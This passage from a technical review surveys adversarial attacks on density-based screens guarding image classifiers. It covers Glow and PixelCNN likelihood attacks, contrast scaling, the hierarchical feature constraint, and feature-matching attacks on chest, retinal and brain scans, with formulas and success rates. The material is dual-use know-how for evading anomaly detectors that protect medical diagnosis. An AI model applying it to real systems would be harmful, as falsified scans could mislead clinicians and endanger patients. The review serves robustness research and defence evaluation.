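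A second experiment in the same paper concerns PixelDefend's other function, which is to clean images before classification. Against attacks built on the undefended classifier, the cleaned images gave 75% accuracy with a budget of 8 grey levels. It is hard to compute a gradient through the whole cleaning procedure, so Uesato and colleagues estimated one by trial:

$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(\mathbf{x}+h\mathbf{v}_i) - J(\mathbf{x}-h\mathbf{v}_i)}{2h}\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

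Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value. The attacker adds a small multiple of the pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and compares the attack objective $J$ for the two. Averaging over many patterns shows roughly which way to move each pixel. With 8,192 estimates per step and up to 100 steps, the attack could need about 819,000 estimates for one photograph, so the researchers tested only 100 photographs. Accuracy fell to 10% or less.

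This second attack has no likelihood term. It shows that cleaning fails to restore the right labels, but it doesn't measure whether PixelCNN would have rejected the inputs.

Uesato and colleagues use the term obscurity for the gap between the worst error within the perturbation budget and the error a particular attack finds. A defence with high obscurity looks strong because the attack is weak. Nobody can measure the gap directly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it.

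### When one model is both classifier and screen

After their proof about class-conditional models, Fetaya and colleagues tested a version of Glow that assigns each class its own Gaussian. Training for likelihood alone gave only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they added a classification loss. In a second version, they also reserved a few of the model's dimensions for the class. These two versions reached 83.2% and 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and at least 99% on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

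Fetaya and colleagues used two attacks. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack uses gradients, and its adaptive form adds a penalty whenever the negative log-likelihood (NLL) exceeds the screen's threshold. The boundary attack needs no gradients. It starts from an image that already has the attacker's target label and moves towards the original image, keeping only the steps that preserve the label. For the adaptive form, they treated everything the screen rejects as one more class, "non-image". Random noise, the usual starting point, falls into that class, so they started from a genuine image of the target class. In a hospital, the equivalent attack would start from an X-ray of a collapsed lung and move towards the patient's healthy X-ray.

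The table gives the share of attacks that changed the label, passed the screen and stayed within the budget. Ranges cover the two versions of the model.

| Images | Attack | Aimed at the classifier alone | Aimed at classifier and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | CW | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| Digits | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, at least 94% of adaptive CW attacks failed, but the boundary attack succeeded every time against the same models. A designer who had run only the CW attack would therefore have overestimated the models' robustness. The boundary attack needed only very small changes, within an $L_2$ distance of 33/255, or typically about 0.6 grey levels per pixel value. It succeeded even though the threshold was strict, accepting only 78.6% of clean test photographs. A clinic could not use a screen that rejects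 a fifth of its ordinary scans.

The 0% for digits reflects a failure of the adaptive search rather than a success of the screen. The oblivious boundary attack, which an informed attacker could also use, got past the screen 36% to 43% of the time. Fetaya and colleagues suggest that the adaptive search gets stuck because the model correctly gives low likelihood to the images between two digits. The oblivious attack can pass through those images to the other digit. The budget for digits was much larger, with a typical change of about 12 grey levels per pixel.

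To check the explanation, they blended pairs of real images from different classes:

$$\mathbf{x}_\alpha = \alpha\,\mathbf{x}_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x}_0$$

They sampled 100 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each pair. The screen accepted every blend for only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs of digits, but for all 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs. On average, the blended photographs had a slightly higher likelihood than the real ones. This fits the earlier finding that simple images tend to get higher likelihoods. An equal blend of two unrelated photographs with the same pixel variance has about half that variance, and so less contrast. Two overlaid digits, however, make a more complicated figure than either digit alone.

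Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference to how much images vary within a class. The class determines most of the pixels in an image of a 3, but images of cats also differ in pose, background and lighting. They pasted digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds, which kept classification easy (98% accuracy) but made the density much harder to model. Blends of these images then behaved just as blends of CIFAR-10 images had. They report this result only for blends, so it supports their explanation of the boundary attack but does not test the attack itself.

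Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) take a more favourable view of such models in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*. Their deep Bayes classifiers work on the same principle but use variational autoencoders instead of a flow. In their main tests, these classifiers usually withstood attacks better than conventional networks. The tests also used one screen that rejected images with a low density overall and another that rejected images with a low density under the predicted label. The attacker knew the classifier but did not know that a screen was in use.

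Li and colleagues report the adaptive test in an appendix, where they gave the attacker full knowledge of both parts and allowed changes of up to 51 grey levels per pixel on digit images. The next table shows the results for one of their models with the screen that uses the predicted label. The last column is the share of wrong answers multiplied by the share of successful attacks that the screen missed.

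| Weight $\lambda$ on the screen | Correct answers | Successful attacks detected | Wrong answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

With a small weight, the attack usually fools the classifier but the screen detects it. With a large weight, the attack evades the screen but the classifier usually gets the right answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack cannot fool the classifier and evade the screen at once. The two goals do conflict, but this conclusion is too strong, because at the best weight about 22% of attacks end in a wrong answer that passes the screen. A few of those digits might have been misclassified without an attack. An attacker who tried all four weights on each digit would do at least as well.

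The conflict was much weaker when the task was to tell photographs of aeroplanes and frogs apart. One model was about 60% accurate under attack, and the screen detected about 6% of attacks. For another model, these figures were about 30% and 1%. The attacker therefore got an undetected wrong answer on at least a third of photographs with the first model and nearly 70% with the second. This attack could change each pixel by about 25 grey levels, which is enough for a person to notice.

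The results hardly changed when the penalty's weight went from 0.1 to 10,000. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack keeps finding the same region where the model wrongly assigns high density. The form of the penalty may also contribute, because the penalty is zero once the image passes the screen, whatever its weight.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that adaptive attacks work poorly on digits but succeed on photographs. The boundary attack did the most damage in Fetaya and colleagues' tests, and they point out that Li and colleagues never ran it. Li and colleagues did check whether misleading gradients explained their classifiers' resistance, and an attack that estimates gradients by trial did worse than one that uses the exact gradient. But the attack that estimates gradients also starts at the original image, so it doesn't replace a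 test that starts from a genuine image of the other class.

### Making foreign images score like normal ones

An OOD attack has no diagnosis to change, so it only has to control the score. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, trained Glow on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and picked 160 faces at random. They then took one picture of a coloured spiral and made 160 altered copies, each with a different face as its target:

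$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'} \; \big(\mathrm{NLL}(\mathbf{x}') - \mathrm{NLL}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{face}})\big)^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}_{\text{spiral}}\|_2 \le 10$$

The two sets of 160 NLLs had almost identical distributions, although the altered pictures still showed spirals. A typicality test would not help because it uses only the NLL. The spirals had the same range of NLLs as the faces, so no threshold or band could separate them.

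The budget is equivalent to a typical change of about 23 grey levels in each of the 12,288 values, which would be large for a misclassification attack. Liang and colleagues also started from checkerboards and produced images that looked alike but had different NLLs. So the attacker can choose the score, not just lower it as far as possible.

Liang and colleagues blame a shortage of training data, which leaves regions of the flow's latent space empty of training images. The shortage probably makes the attack easier, but more data might not prevent it, since even a perfect Gaussian model gives an average score to a flat grey square.

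Liang and colleagues identify two kinds of screen that their algorithm does not defeat. The first uses reconstruction error. If an attacker gives a foreign image the same internal code as a normal image, the autoencoder reconstructs the normal image, which looks nothing like the input, so the error is large. This argument doesn't cover an attacker who minimises the reconstruction error directly. The second is Certified Certain Uncertainty, which fits mixtures of Gaussians to the pixels. Liang and colleagues could not break it, but they warn that such mixtures are hard to fit to high-dimensional data such as medical images.

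Some manipulation needs no optimisation at all. The contrast trick of Zhang and colleagues, which gave house numbers the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs, follows from the approximation that Nalisnick and colleagues derived for a restricted flow. Scaling an image's differences from the average image by a factor $k$ multiplies the pixel covariance by $k^2$. The gap in average log-likelihood between the foreign population and the normal one then becomes

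$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\mathbf{H}\,(k^2\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\text{foreign}} - \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\text{normal}})\big\}$$

where $\mathbf{H}$ describes how the log-density curves. Setting the gap to zero gives

$$k^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\text{normal}})}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\text{foreign}})}$$

If the curvature is the same in every direction, $k$ is the ratio of the two populations' typical pixel spreads. For foreign images with half the normal spread, $k$ is 2, the same factor that worked for house numbers.

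Doubling the contrast of the house-number images lowers their overly high likelihood to the normal range, so both a typicality test and a one-sided screen accept them. For out-of-distribution images whose likelihood is too low, the attacker would reduce the contrast instead. Zhang and colleagues shifted likelihoods this way for almost all the pairs of datasets they tried, and they report that the method also works on variational autoencoders.

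The attacker needs a suitable factor but not the model's parameters. Anyone with a sample of normal images can estimate the factor from their spread, and anyone who can see whether the screen accepts an image can try ten factors in turn. The calculation matches only the averages of two populations, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular image will pass. The attack still takes much less effort than the one on CelebA, and changing the contrast leaves none of the fine noise that might make someone suspicious.

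### Making normal images score like foreign ones

An attacker might also want the screen to reject genuine scans. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) reports this kind of attack on Glow. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels raised the NLL of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog from 1.6 to 150 bits per dimension, though the frog looked much the same. A model that assigns equal probability to every pixel value gives an NLL of only 8 bits per dimension, so practically any screen would reject the altered photograph.

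If someone altered every file on its way from the scanner, a hospital department that handles 1,000 scans a day would have to review all of them by hand, instead of just 50 false alarms. Staff might then raise the threshold or turn off the screening, which would let other attacks through.

Pope and colleagues work out the most damaging change for a linear flow, whose density is a Gaussian. From the mean, the log-density falls fastest along the direction in which normal images vary least. If the variance in that direction is $v_{\min}$, a change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the log-density by $\varepsilon^2/(2v_{\min})$ nats.

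Faint pixel-by-pixel noise can greatly lower an image's likelihood because neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are jointly Gaussian, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, the direction in which both get brighter together has a variance of 1.98. The direction in which one gets brighter and the other darker has a variance of 0.02. A change of length 0.5 from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.06 nats in the first direction and 6.25 nats in the second.

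The paper also demonstrates an attack in the opposite direction, which lowers the NLL of a random noise image to 4.2. That is very low for noise, but still above Glow's average of 3.35 on CIFAR-10. Whether the image would pass as in-distribution depends on the threshold, so the attack on the frog is clearer evidence that detection can fail.

Pope and colleagues propose to train the flow on attacked images as well as clean ones. In their example, the frog's NLL then changes little under attack, and its score without an attack is similar to before. For a spherical Gaussian they prove that repeated training on attacked images makes the likelihood as stable as desired. Each round leaves the mean alone and multiplies the variance by a constant $1+\alpha$, so after $m$ rounds the log-density is

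$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = -\frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}{2\sigma^2(1+\alpha)^m} + \text{constant}$$

However, the training described in the theorem doesn't protect a screen, because it divides every squared distance by the same number and so leaves the ranking of images unchanged. If the designer resets the threshold to reject the same 5% of clean images, the screen makes the same decisions as before, including on attacked images.

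A deep flow can change its ranking during training, so the method may help there. But it trains the model to treat images with small, carefully chosen noise as normal, which could make the screen less likely to reject a scan whose noise changes the diagnosis. Testing this would require measuring false alarms and missed attacks on the same trained model.

### What might change with medical scans

Pope and colleagues give medical anomaly detection as a reason to study these attacks, but their frog example comes from a model trained on everyday photographs. Liang and colleagues used medical images, but only in attacks on classifier features. The success rates above therefore don't apply directly to a likelihood-based detector trained on chest X-rays.

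The size of a scan probably helps the attacker. In the standard Gaussian example, suppose someone moves each of the $d$ pixels away from zero by a small amount $h$. The average distance of a pixel from zero is about 0.80, so the log-density falls by roughly $0.80\,d\,h$. The log-densities of normal samples have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$. Measured in those standard deviations, the shift is

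$$\frac{0.80\,d\,h}{\sqrt{d/2}} \approx 1.13\,h\sqrt{d}$$

With $h = 0.01$, or 1% of a pixel's own spread, the score of a CIFAR-10-sized image moves by about 0.6 standard deviations. The score of a 256 by 256 film moves by 2.9, and the score of a 1,024 by 1,024 film by nearly 12. Moving the pixels towards zero raises the score by about the same amount. Real films don't consist of independent pixels, so the exact figures won't apply to them. But the effect is fairly general, because many tiny changes in a chosen direction add up while random variation partly cancels.

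Whether the boundary attack works may also depend on how much the images vary in ways unrelated to the diagnosis. Two healthy chest films differ in the patient's build, position and heart shape, while a small lung collapse may alter only a small part of the image. In this respect a chest film seems closer to a CIFAR-10 photograph than to a digit, which suggests that the attack could work. But chest films resemble each other far more than photographs do. A blend of two films might show a double set of ribs, and a good model could assign it a low likelihood, as it does with two overlaid digits. Only an experiment on chest films could show which effect is stronger.

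Screens built on diffusion models are also harder to attack in practice, because their scores can depend on random noise and take many steps to compute. Other defences with these properties have failed. Uesato and colleagues attacked a classifier that randomly resizes and pads its input images. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 36% against an attack that used a fixed set of resizings, but fell to about 1% when they averaged the gradient over fresh random draws. PixelDefend's cleaning was slow and hard to differentiate, but the trial-based attack still defeated it. Neither defence is a diffusion screen, so these results don't show how often attacks on one would succeed. However, they mean that a failed gradient attack on a diffusion score would be weak evidence of security unless the attacker had also averaged over the noise and tried a search without exact gradients.

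## Attacks on feature density in medical classifiers

Attacks on the classifier's features have produced some of the clearest successes against density screens on medical images. On chest X-rays, one attack lowered the AUC of a Mahalanobis screen from 100% to 0.0% while changing each pixel by at most one grey level. An AUC of 0 means that the attacked X-rays scored as more normal than the genuine ones, so a screen that also rejected suspiciously normal images might have caught them.

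### The hierarchical feature constraint

An oblivious attack follows only the classification loss, so it pushes the features of a medical image steadily outwards. In 2020, Yao and colleagues introduced the hierarchical feature constraint (HFC), an extra term that holds the features in place. An attacker can add it to PGD, BIM and most other gradient attacks.

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to report pneumonia on a healthy film. They run the training films that show pneumonia through the classifier and average each feature map, which gives one vector per film at every layer. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to the vectors of each layer. At every step of the attack, they find the Gaussian in each layer under which the altered film is most probable, and add the film's squared Mahalanobis distance from it to the loss:

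$$J_{\text{total}} = J\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\,t\big) + \sum_{l} \frac{\lambda_l}{2}\,(\mathbf{z}_l-\boldsymbol{\mu}_l)^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_l^{-1}(\mathbf{z}_l-\boldsymbol{\mu}_l)$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathbf{z}_l$ contains the film's features at layer $l$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_l$ and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_l$ are the mean and covariance of the chosen Gaussian. The weight $\lambda_l$ is 1 over the number of features in the layer. Under a Gaussian, a clean film's squared distance equals the number of features on average, so a typical clean film adds about 1/2 at every layer, regardless of the layer's width.

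In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested an attack that could change each pixel by up to 1/256 of the brightness range, or about one grey level. It made the changes in 100 steps, each a fiftieth of a grey level. Saving the result as an 8-bit file would round every change to a whole grey level, which might undo some of the adjustment. Many scanners record thousands of levels, so rounding would be less of a problem with their original files.

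In HFC, the attacker knows the classifier's weights and has its training images, but doesn't know which detector is in use and assumes only that it examines features. A fully informed attacker might be more successful than the results below suggest.

### Results on retinal, chest and brain scans

Yao and colleagues used 3,663 retinal photographs, 5,863 chest X-rays and 1,486 CT volumes of brain haemorrhages. The table gives each detector's AUC (in per cent) against PGD without and with HFC.

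| Detector | Retina | Chest | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 100.0 → 4.2 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
| Kernel density | 99.4 → 73.4 | 100.0 → 82.3 | 100.0 → 61.5 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 99.6 → 73.2 | 100.0 → 49.1 | 100.0 → 49.3 |
| Support vector machine | 99.8 → 23.1 | 100.0 → 5.8 | 100.0 → 75.5 |

The attack also fooled the classifier, with success rates of 99.5% on retinal photographs, 90.9% on chest X-rays and 100% on brain scans. However, only a small share of scans was held back for testing the detectors, about 320 chest X-rays and about 74 brain volumes, judging by the paper's description of how it split the data.

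Kernel density held up best on chest X-rays. At a threshold that rejects 10% of clean films, it detected 50.5% of the attacked ones, so about 45% of all attempts ended in an undetected wrong diagnosis. But it detected only 7.9% when the researchers added HFC to a different attack, the momentum iterative method, which carries some of each step's direction into the next. That attack fooled the classifier 98.1% of the time, so about 90% of attempts ended in an undetected wrong diagnosis.

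All the detectors had been trained on conventional attacks. The Mahalanobis screen uses a logistic regression to combine the distances from different layers, and the attacked images in its training data all had unusually large distances. A regression retrained on HFC images might learn to flag unusually small distances too. The figures therefore apply only to detectors that haven't been trained on HFC images.

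The same Mahalanobis term also works as an ordinary anomaly score. Yao and colleagues pasted synthetic lesions of various sizes and numbers into clean images and used the term at the last layer to detect them. The AUC was 84.9% to 97.2% on retinal photographs and 94.4% to 99.7% on chest X-rays. A score that detects visible, unoptimised anomalies can thus still be useless against an attacker who minimises it.

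### Why medical features are easy to hide

In the stress test described earlier, small pixel changes moved the features of medical images much further than those of photographs. Yao and colleagues argue that this makes it easier for an attacker to evade detection. With BIM and a budget of 16 grey levels on CIFAR-10, HFC lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUC only from 99.0% to 76.4%. On chest X-rays, a budget of one grey level was enough to lower it from 100% to 0.0%.

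Medical attacks were easier to camouflage than CIFAR-10 attacks from most of the detectors in this comparison, but kernel density gave the opposite result. HFC lowered its AUC from 87.5% to 24.0% on CIFAR-10 but only to 71.3% on chest X-rays. The perturbation budgets for the two datasets also differ, because one grey level is too little to fool the CIFAR-10 classifier reliably.

Image size may also matter. BIM needed smaller changes to fool the classifier of 3D brain scans than to fool the classifiers of 2D images. The 3D classifier became harder to fool when Yao and colleagues halved the resolution of the volumes in each direction, leaving an eighth of the voxels. This fits the earlier calculation in which many tiny changes add up, but the experiment measured only wrong diagnoses, not whether the attacks evaded detection.

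### Comparison with other adaptive attacks

HFC pulls features towards those of a whole population of scans. An older approach aims to match the features of one real scan, chosen as a guide. Other attacks add the score of one detector to the classification loss. The table compares these attacks on retinal photographs, all using BIM and a budget of one grey level. The middle columns give AUCs and the last column gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier, all in per cent.

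| Attack | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | Local dimensionality | Fooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random guide | 75.1 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Copy the closest guide | 77.0 | 64.0 | 91.0 | 81.5 |
| Aim at kernel density | 51.6 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 100.0 |
| Aim at local dimensionality | 87.6 | 85.4 | 93.4 | 95.9 |
| HFC | 74.2 | 6.4 | 78.3 | 99.5 |

The attack aimed at kernel density lowered the detector's AUC more than HFC did, almost to chance. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 58.2% under that attack and 70.8% under HFC. The 82.3% in the earlier table therefore shows that a constraint built from Gaussians transfers imperfectly to a detector that doesn't use them, not that kernel density resists an informed attacker.

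Designing an attack against a specific detector doesn't guarantee that it will evade that detector. The attack on local intrinsic dimensionality was less effective against that detector than HFC was. None of these attacks reduced every detector to chance performance, though an attacker who suspected several detectors could add several terms to the attack objective.

Copying the features of a single guide image is hard because two patients differ in anatomy, background and lesion position. A change of one grey level per pixel is too small to reproduce another patient's features at every layer. Matching a population of images instead gives the attacker a wide range of acceptable feature values. The number of Gaussians used to model the population hardly matters. On retinal photographs, the Mahalanobis AUC was 5.9% with a single Gaussian per layer and 7.6% with 64.

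Some of the published figures are wrong. The five detector scores for copying the closest guide on retinal photographs are identical to those for copying a random guide on chest X-rays, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The paper also reports that the support vector machine had an AUC of 8.9% but caught 46.7% of attacked chest films at a 10% false alarm rate. These can't both be right, because catching that many would require an AUC of at least 42%. Neither mistake affects the figures for HFC against the Mahalanobis screen, which are consistent across all three kinds of scan.

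### Attacking without the victim's parameters

A hospital might keep its classifier's weights secret. Yao and colleagues simulated an attack under this condition by training a substitute of the same design on the same data, attacking the substitute with the basic iterative method (BIM), and submitting the resulting images to the original classifier. They raised the maximum change to each pixel to four grey levels.

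| Victim | Mahalanobis AUC, without → with HFC | Fooled classifier, without → with HFC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retina | 100.0 → 9.1 | 83.2 → 68.2 |
| ResNet-50, chest | 95.4 → 85.9 | 85.8 → 76.4 |
| VGG-16, retina | 89.6 → 18.2 | 88.6 → 73.2 |
| VGG-16, chest | 89.2 → 8.6 | 98.3 → 88.9 |

The camouflage transferred well in three cases and mostly failed in the fourth. It also lowered the attacker's success rate against the classifier by 9 to 15 percentage points. An attacker who can't test the detector wouldn't know in advance whether the camouflage would transfer.

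Access to the same training data is a generous assumption. It is realistic if a company trained its product on a public collection, but less so if the scans came from a hospital's private archive. A substitute model trained on other patients' scans would probably learn somewhat different features, and this experiment doesn't show how much less effective that would make the attack.

### Breaking the two Gaussian screens

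Li and Zhu tested their single-Gaussian screen against oblivious attacks, which ignore the screen, and Li, Pan and Zhu did the same for their version with a separate mixture for each diagnosis. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt both screens, repeated the original attacks, and then wrote new ones that took the screens into account. They kept the original perturbation budgets and assumed that the attacker knows the weights, arguing that someone could buy the product and extract them.

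The new attack almost completely defeated the single-Gaussian detector. With the detector's threshold set to reject 5% of clean chest X-rays, the defended system's accuracy was 90.4% under the original attack but 4% under the new one. The detector's AUC fell from 96.9% to 0.

The obvious way to attack this screen is to add its log-density to the loss. Levy and colleagues found this numerically unstable, so they used the ordinary squared distance from the centre of the Gaussian instead:

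$$\hat{s}(\mathbf{z}) = \|\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2$$

The instability probably comes from the inverse covariance matrix. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has a standard deviation of 0.001, and the film differs from the mean by 0.01 in both. The first feature adds 0.0001 to the squared Mahalanobis distance and the second adds 100. The gradient of the distance then depends almost entirely on a feature that hardly varies, and it overwhelms the classification term.

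The simplified distance treats the two features equally, yet lowering it tends to lower the real score as well. If the attacker moves the features straight towards the centre, so that every deviation shrinks by a factor $k$, then

$$\big(k(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\big)^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\big(k(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\big) = k^2\,(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

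Halving every deviation from the centre therefore cuts the squared Mahalanobis distance to a quarter, whatever the screen's covariance matrix is, so an attacker doesn't need to know that matrix. The average features of a sample of clean scans would give a good estimate of the centre. An attacker who can only change pixels won't follow a perfectly straight path towards it, but the result shows that an approximate one is good enough.

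The screen with a mixture for each diagnosis was harder to evade because Li, Pan and Zhu had also trained the classifier on attacked scans. Levy and colleagues attacked it in two stages. They first lowered the classifier's confidence in the right diagnosis until the easiest wrong one to reach took over. They then adjusted the image to raise both the classifier's confidence in that wrong diagnosis and the image's density under its mixture. A target diagnosis fixed from the start might have been out of reach within the small change allowed to the image.

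On cross-sectional retinal scans, the defended system's accuracy fell from 52.1% under the original attack to 14.1% under the new one. On chest X-rays, it fell from 45.4% to 19.4%. These figures are 100% minus the combined error that Li, Pan and Zhu defined, which also counts rejected clean scans. The defence was already weak, as the screen failed on about half of the scans even without an adaptive attack. Part of the remaining accuracy may be due to the classifier's training rather than the screen, since the experiment doesn't separate the two.

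These results support those of Yao and colleagues. A different research group built the screens from published descriptions, used other scan datasets and chose a cruder attack, and still got an AUC of 0 for a Gaussian screen on chest X-rays.

### What an AUC near 0 means

At an AUC of 0%, a screen separates attacked scans from clean ones perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. The attacks caused this by reducing the distance with no lower limit. If the clean features followed a 2,000-dimensional Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distances would average 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 63. An attacked scan at 1,000 would easily pass a one-sided screen, although almost no clean scan would score that low. The blank grey square in the earlier Gaussian example would pass for the same reason.

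Reversing the detector's score does not solve the problem. Liang and colleagues considered this for another detector, whose AUC was 20.3% on out-of-distribution images made from a picture of a coloured spiral. Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 79.7%, but the detector would then misrank the ordinary out-of-distribution images it had previously ranked correctly. A two-sided threshold avoids this.

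The published figures allow a rough check of how well a two-sided screen would work against HFC. Suppose the screen rejects the 2.5% of clean scans with the lowest scores and the 2.5% with the highest. An attacked scan that passes the lower limit must score higher than at least 2.5% of clean scans, so if a share $q$ of attacked scans passed it, the AUC would be at least $0.025\,q$. For chest X-rays under PGD, the AUC rounds to 0.0%, so it is below 0.05% and $q$ is at most 2%. The screen would therefore have rejected at least 98% of the attacked X-rays.

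It would have done worse when Yao and colleagues combined HFC with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. On retinal photographs, the Mahalanobis AUC was then 33.0%, and no attacked image scored above the 90th percentile of clean ones. An attacked image below the lower limit can outscore at most 2.5% of clean images, and one above it can outscore at most 90%. So

$$0.330 \le 0.9\,q + 0.025\,(1-q)$$

which gives $q \ge 0.35$. At least 35% of the attacked retinal photographs would have passed the two-sided screen, and the same calculation gives at least 23% for chest X-rays. Nobody had designed the attack to pass it. A two-sided threshold would therefore be a cheap improvement, but some of the published attacks would already get through.

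An attacker who expects the lower limit can aim for a normal score, as in the attacks on image likelihood. They would replace the squared distance $D^2$ in the loss with $(D^2 - D_0^2)^2$, where $D_0^2$ is the squared distance of a clean scan.

Liang and colleagues attacked a Mahalanobis screen on CIFAR-10 that averages the distances from several layers. They started from random noise and altered each image until its score matched that of a real photograph. The AUC was 50.0%, with or without the refinement that Lee and colleagues had added to the score. When they instead matched the features, the AUC was 46.7% without the refinement and 17.9% with it. Matching the score was both easier and more effective than matching the features.

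The AUC also depends on which clean images the researchers choose. In an example from outside medicine, *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares attacked fake portraits with genuine video frames saved as compressed JPEG files. The Mahalanobis AUC was close to 0 because compression had moved the genuine images further from the centre than the attack had moved the fakes. The attack did not target the Mahalanobis distance. A hospital that receives scans with different compression or processing would similarly have a wide range of normal scores, so the two limits of its screen would be further apart.

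### Foreign images with a patient's features

Matching the features themselves would defeat every screen that uses only those features, including a two-sided one. Liang and colleagues tried this on two medical classifiers. Their OOD attack starts from a foreign image and solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'} \; \|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}') - \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{scan}})\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}_{\text{foreign}}\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

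where $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector of 512 features just before the classifier's output. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and takes 10,000 steps.

One classifier sorted cross-sectional scans of the retina into four classes with over 95% accuracy. The foreign image was a greyscale photograph of the back of the eye, which an eye clinic could easily submit by mistake because doctors may need both types of image. The researchers made 968 altered copies of this photograph, one for each test scan. They repeated the experiment starting from random noise. The other classifier was designed to detect COVID-19 in CT images of the lungs, and its foreign images were a chest X-ray and random noise.

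On the lung classifier, the altered image's features usually differed from the scan's by an average of less than 0.1% of the scan's largest feature. Liang and colleagues report that the features also nearly matched on the retinal classifier. A classifier therefore gives the altered image practically the same diagnosis and confidence as the scan. The altered photographs and X-rays were still recognizable as such.

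The researchers didn't run a density screen on these two classifiers, and very close features don't guarantee a similar Mahalanobis distance. If the largest feature is 5, an error of 0.1% of that value is 0.005, which could add 25 to the squared distance in a feature whose standard deviation is only 0.001. A classifier may well have a few features that hardly vary on normal scans. An attacker who knew the screen could avoid this increase by matching its score as well.

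The perturbation budget was also much larger than for HFC. It corresponds to a typical change of 7 to 11 grey levels per value for the eye photograph, depending on whether the file has three colour channels or one, and 13 to 23 for noise and the lung images. A large budget matters less for an OOD attack, but it means the experiment provides no evidence about very small changes.

### Why counting images doesn't prove the attack will work

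Liang and colleagues explain their success with a counting argument. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, so there are $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible images. The 512 features take up 32 bits each, so there are at most $2^{16{,}384}$ feature vectors. By the pigeonhole principle, many images must share a feature vector, and on average each vector would have $2^{1{,}187{,}840}$ images.

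This proves that different images can have the same features, but an attacker needs an image that shares its features with a real scan, is foreign, and lies within the budget of the starting image. To argue that the first two conditions can be met, Liang and colleagues assume that the classifier scatters foreign images evenly and at random over all the feature vectors, so that almost every vector belongs to some foreign image. But a neural network doesn't scatter images at random, since similar images usually get similar features.

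Even when many images share the same features, an attacker with a small pixel budget may be unable to reach any of them. Suppose an encoder's only feature is the average brightness of the image. An enormous number of images have any given average. But if a wrist film averages 60, a chest film averages 120, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels, the attacker can raise the wrist film's average only to 64, so no image with the chest film's average is within reach.

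Counting the images within the budget doesn't show that any of them has features close to those of a real scan. If each value can change by up to 4 levels, it has up to nine possibilities, so there are as many as $2^{477{,}000}$ such images. Many of them must share features with one another, but those features may all be far from a real scan's.

What matters is how strongly the features respond to the pixels. For a linear feature $z = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, the smallest change that moves it by an amount $\Delta$ has an $L_2$ norm of

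$$\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2 = \frac{|\Delta|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|_2}$$

Average brightness is hard to change because its $\|\mathbf{w}\|_2$ is very small. The features of a trained classifier can respond far more strongly, and the stress tests suggest that this is particularly true of medical classifiers. With 512 features, the attacker also needs a single change to the image that moves all of them correctly. This was possible in experiments on two medical classifiers at the budgets used, which the counting argument could not have established.

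### Matching a whole population of clean images

The hardest misclassification attack to detect is one that produces a population of images whose features match those of a clean population at every layer. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) built the statistical indistinguishability attack to do this, but they tested it only on photographs.

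The attack alters 250 images together. It compares them with a sample of clean images that the classifier assigns to the labels the attacker wants, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{n},\mathbf{n}')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{n})]$$
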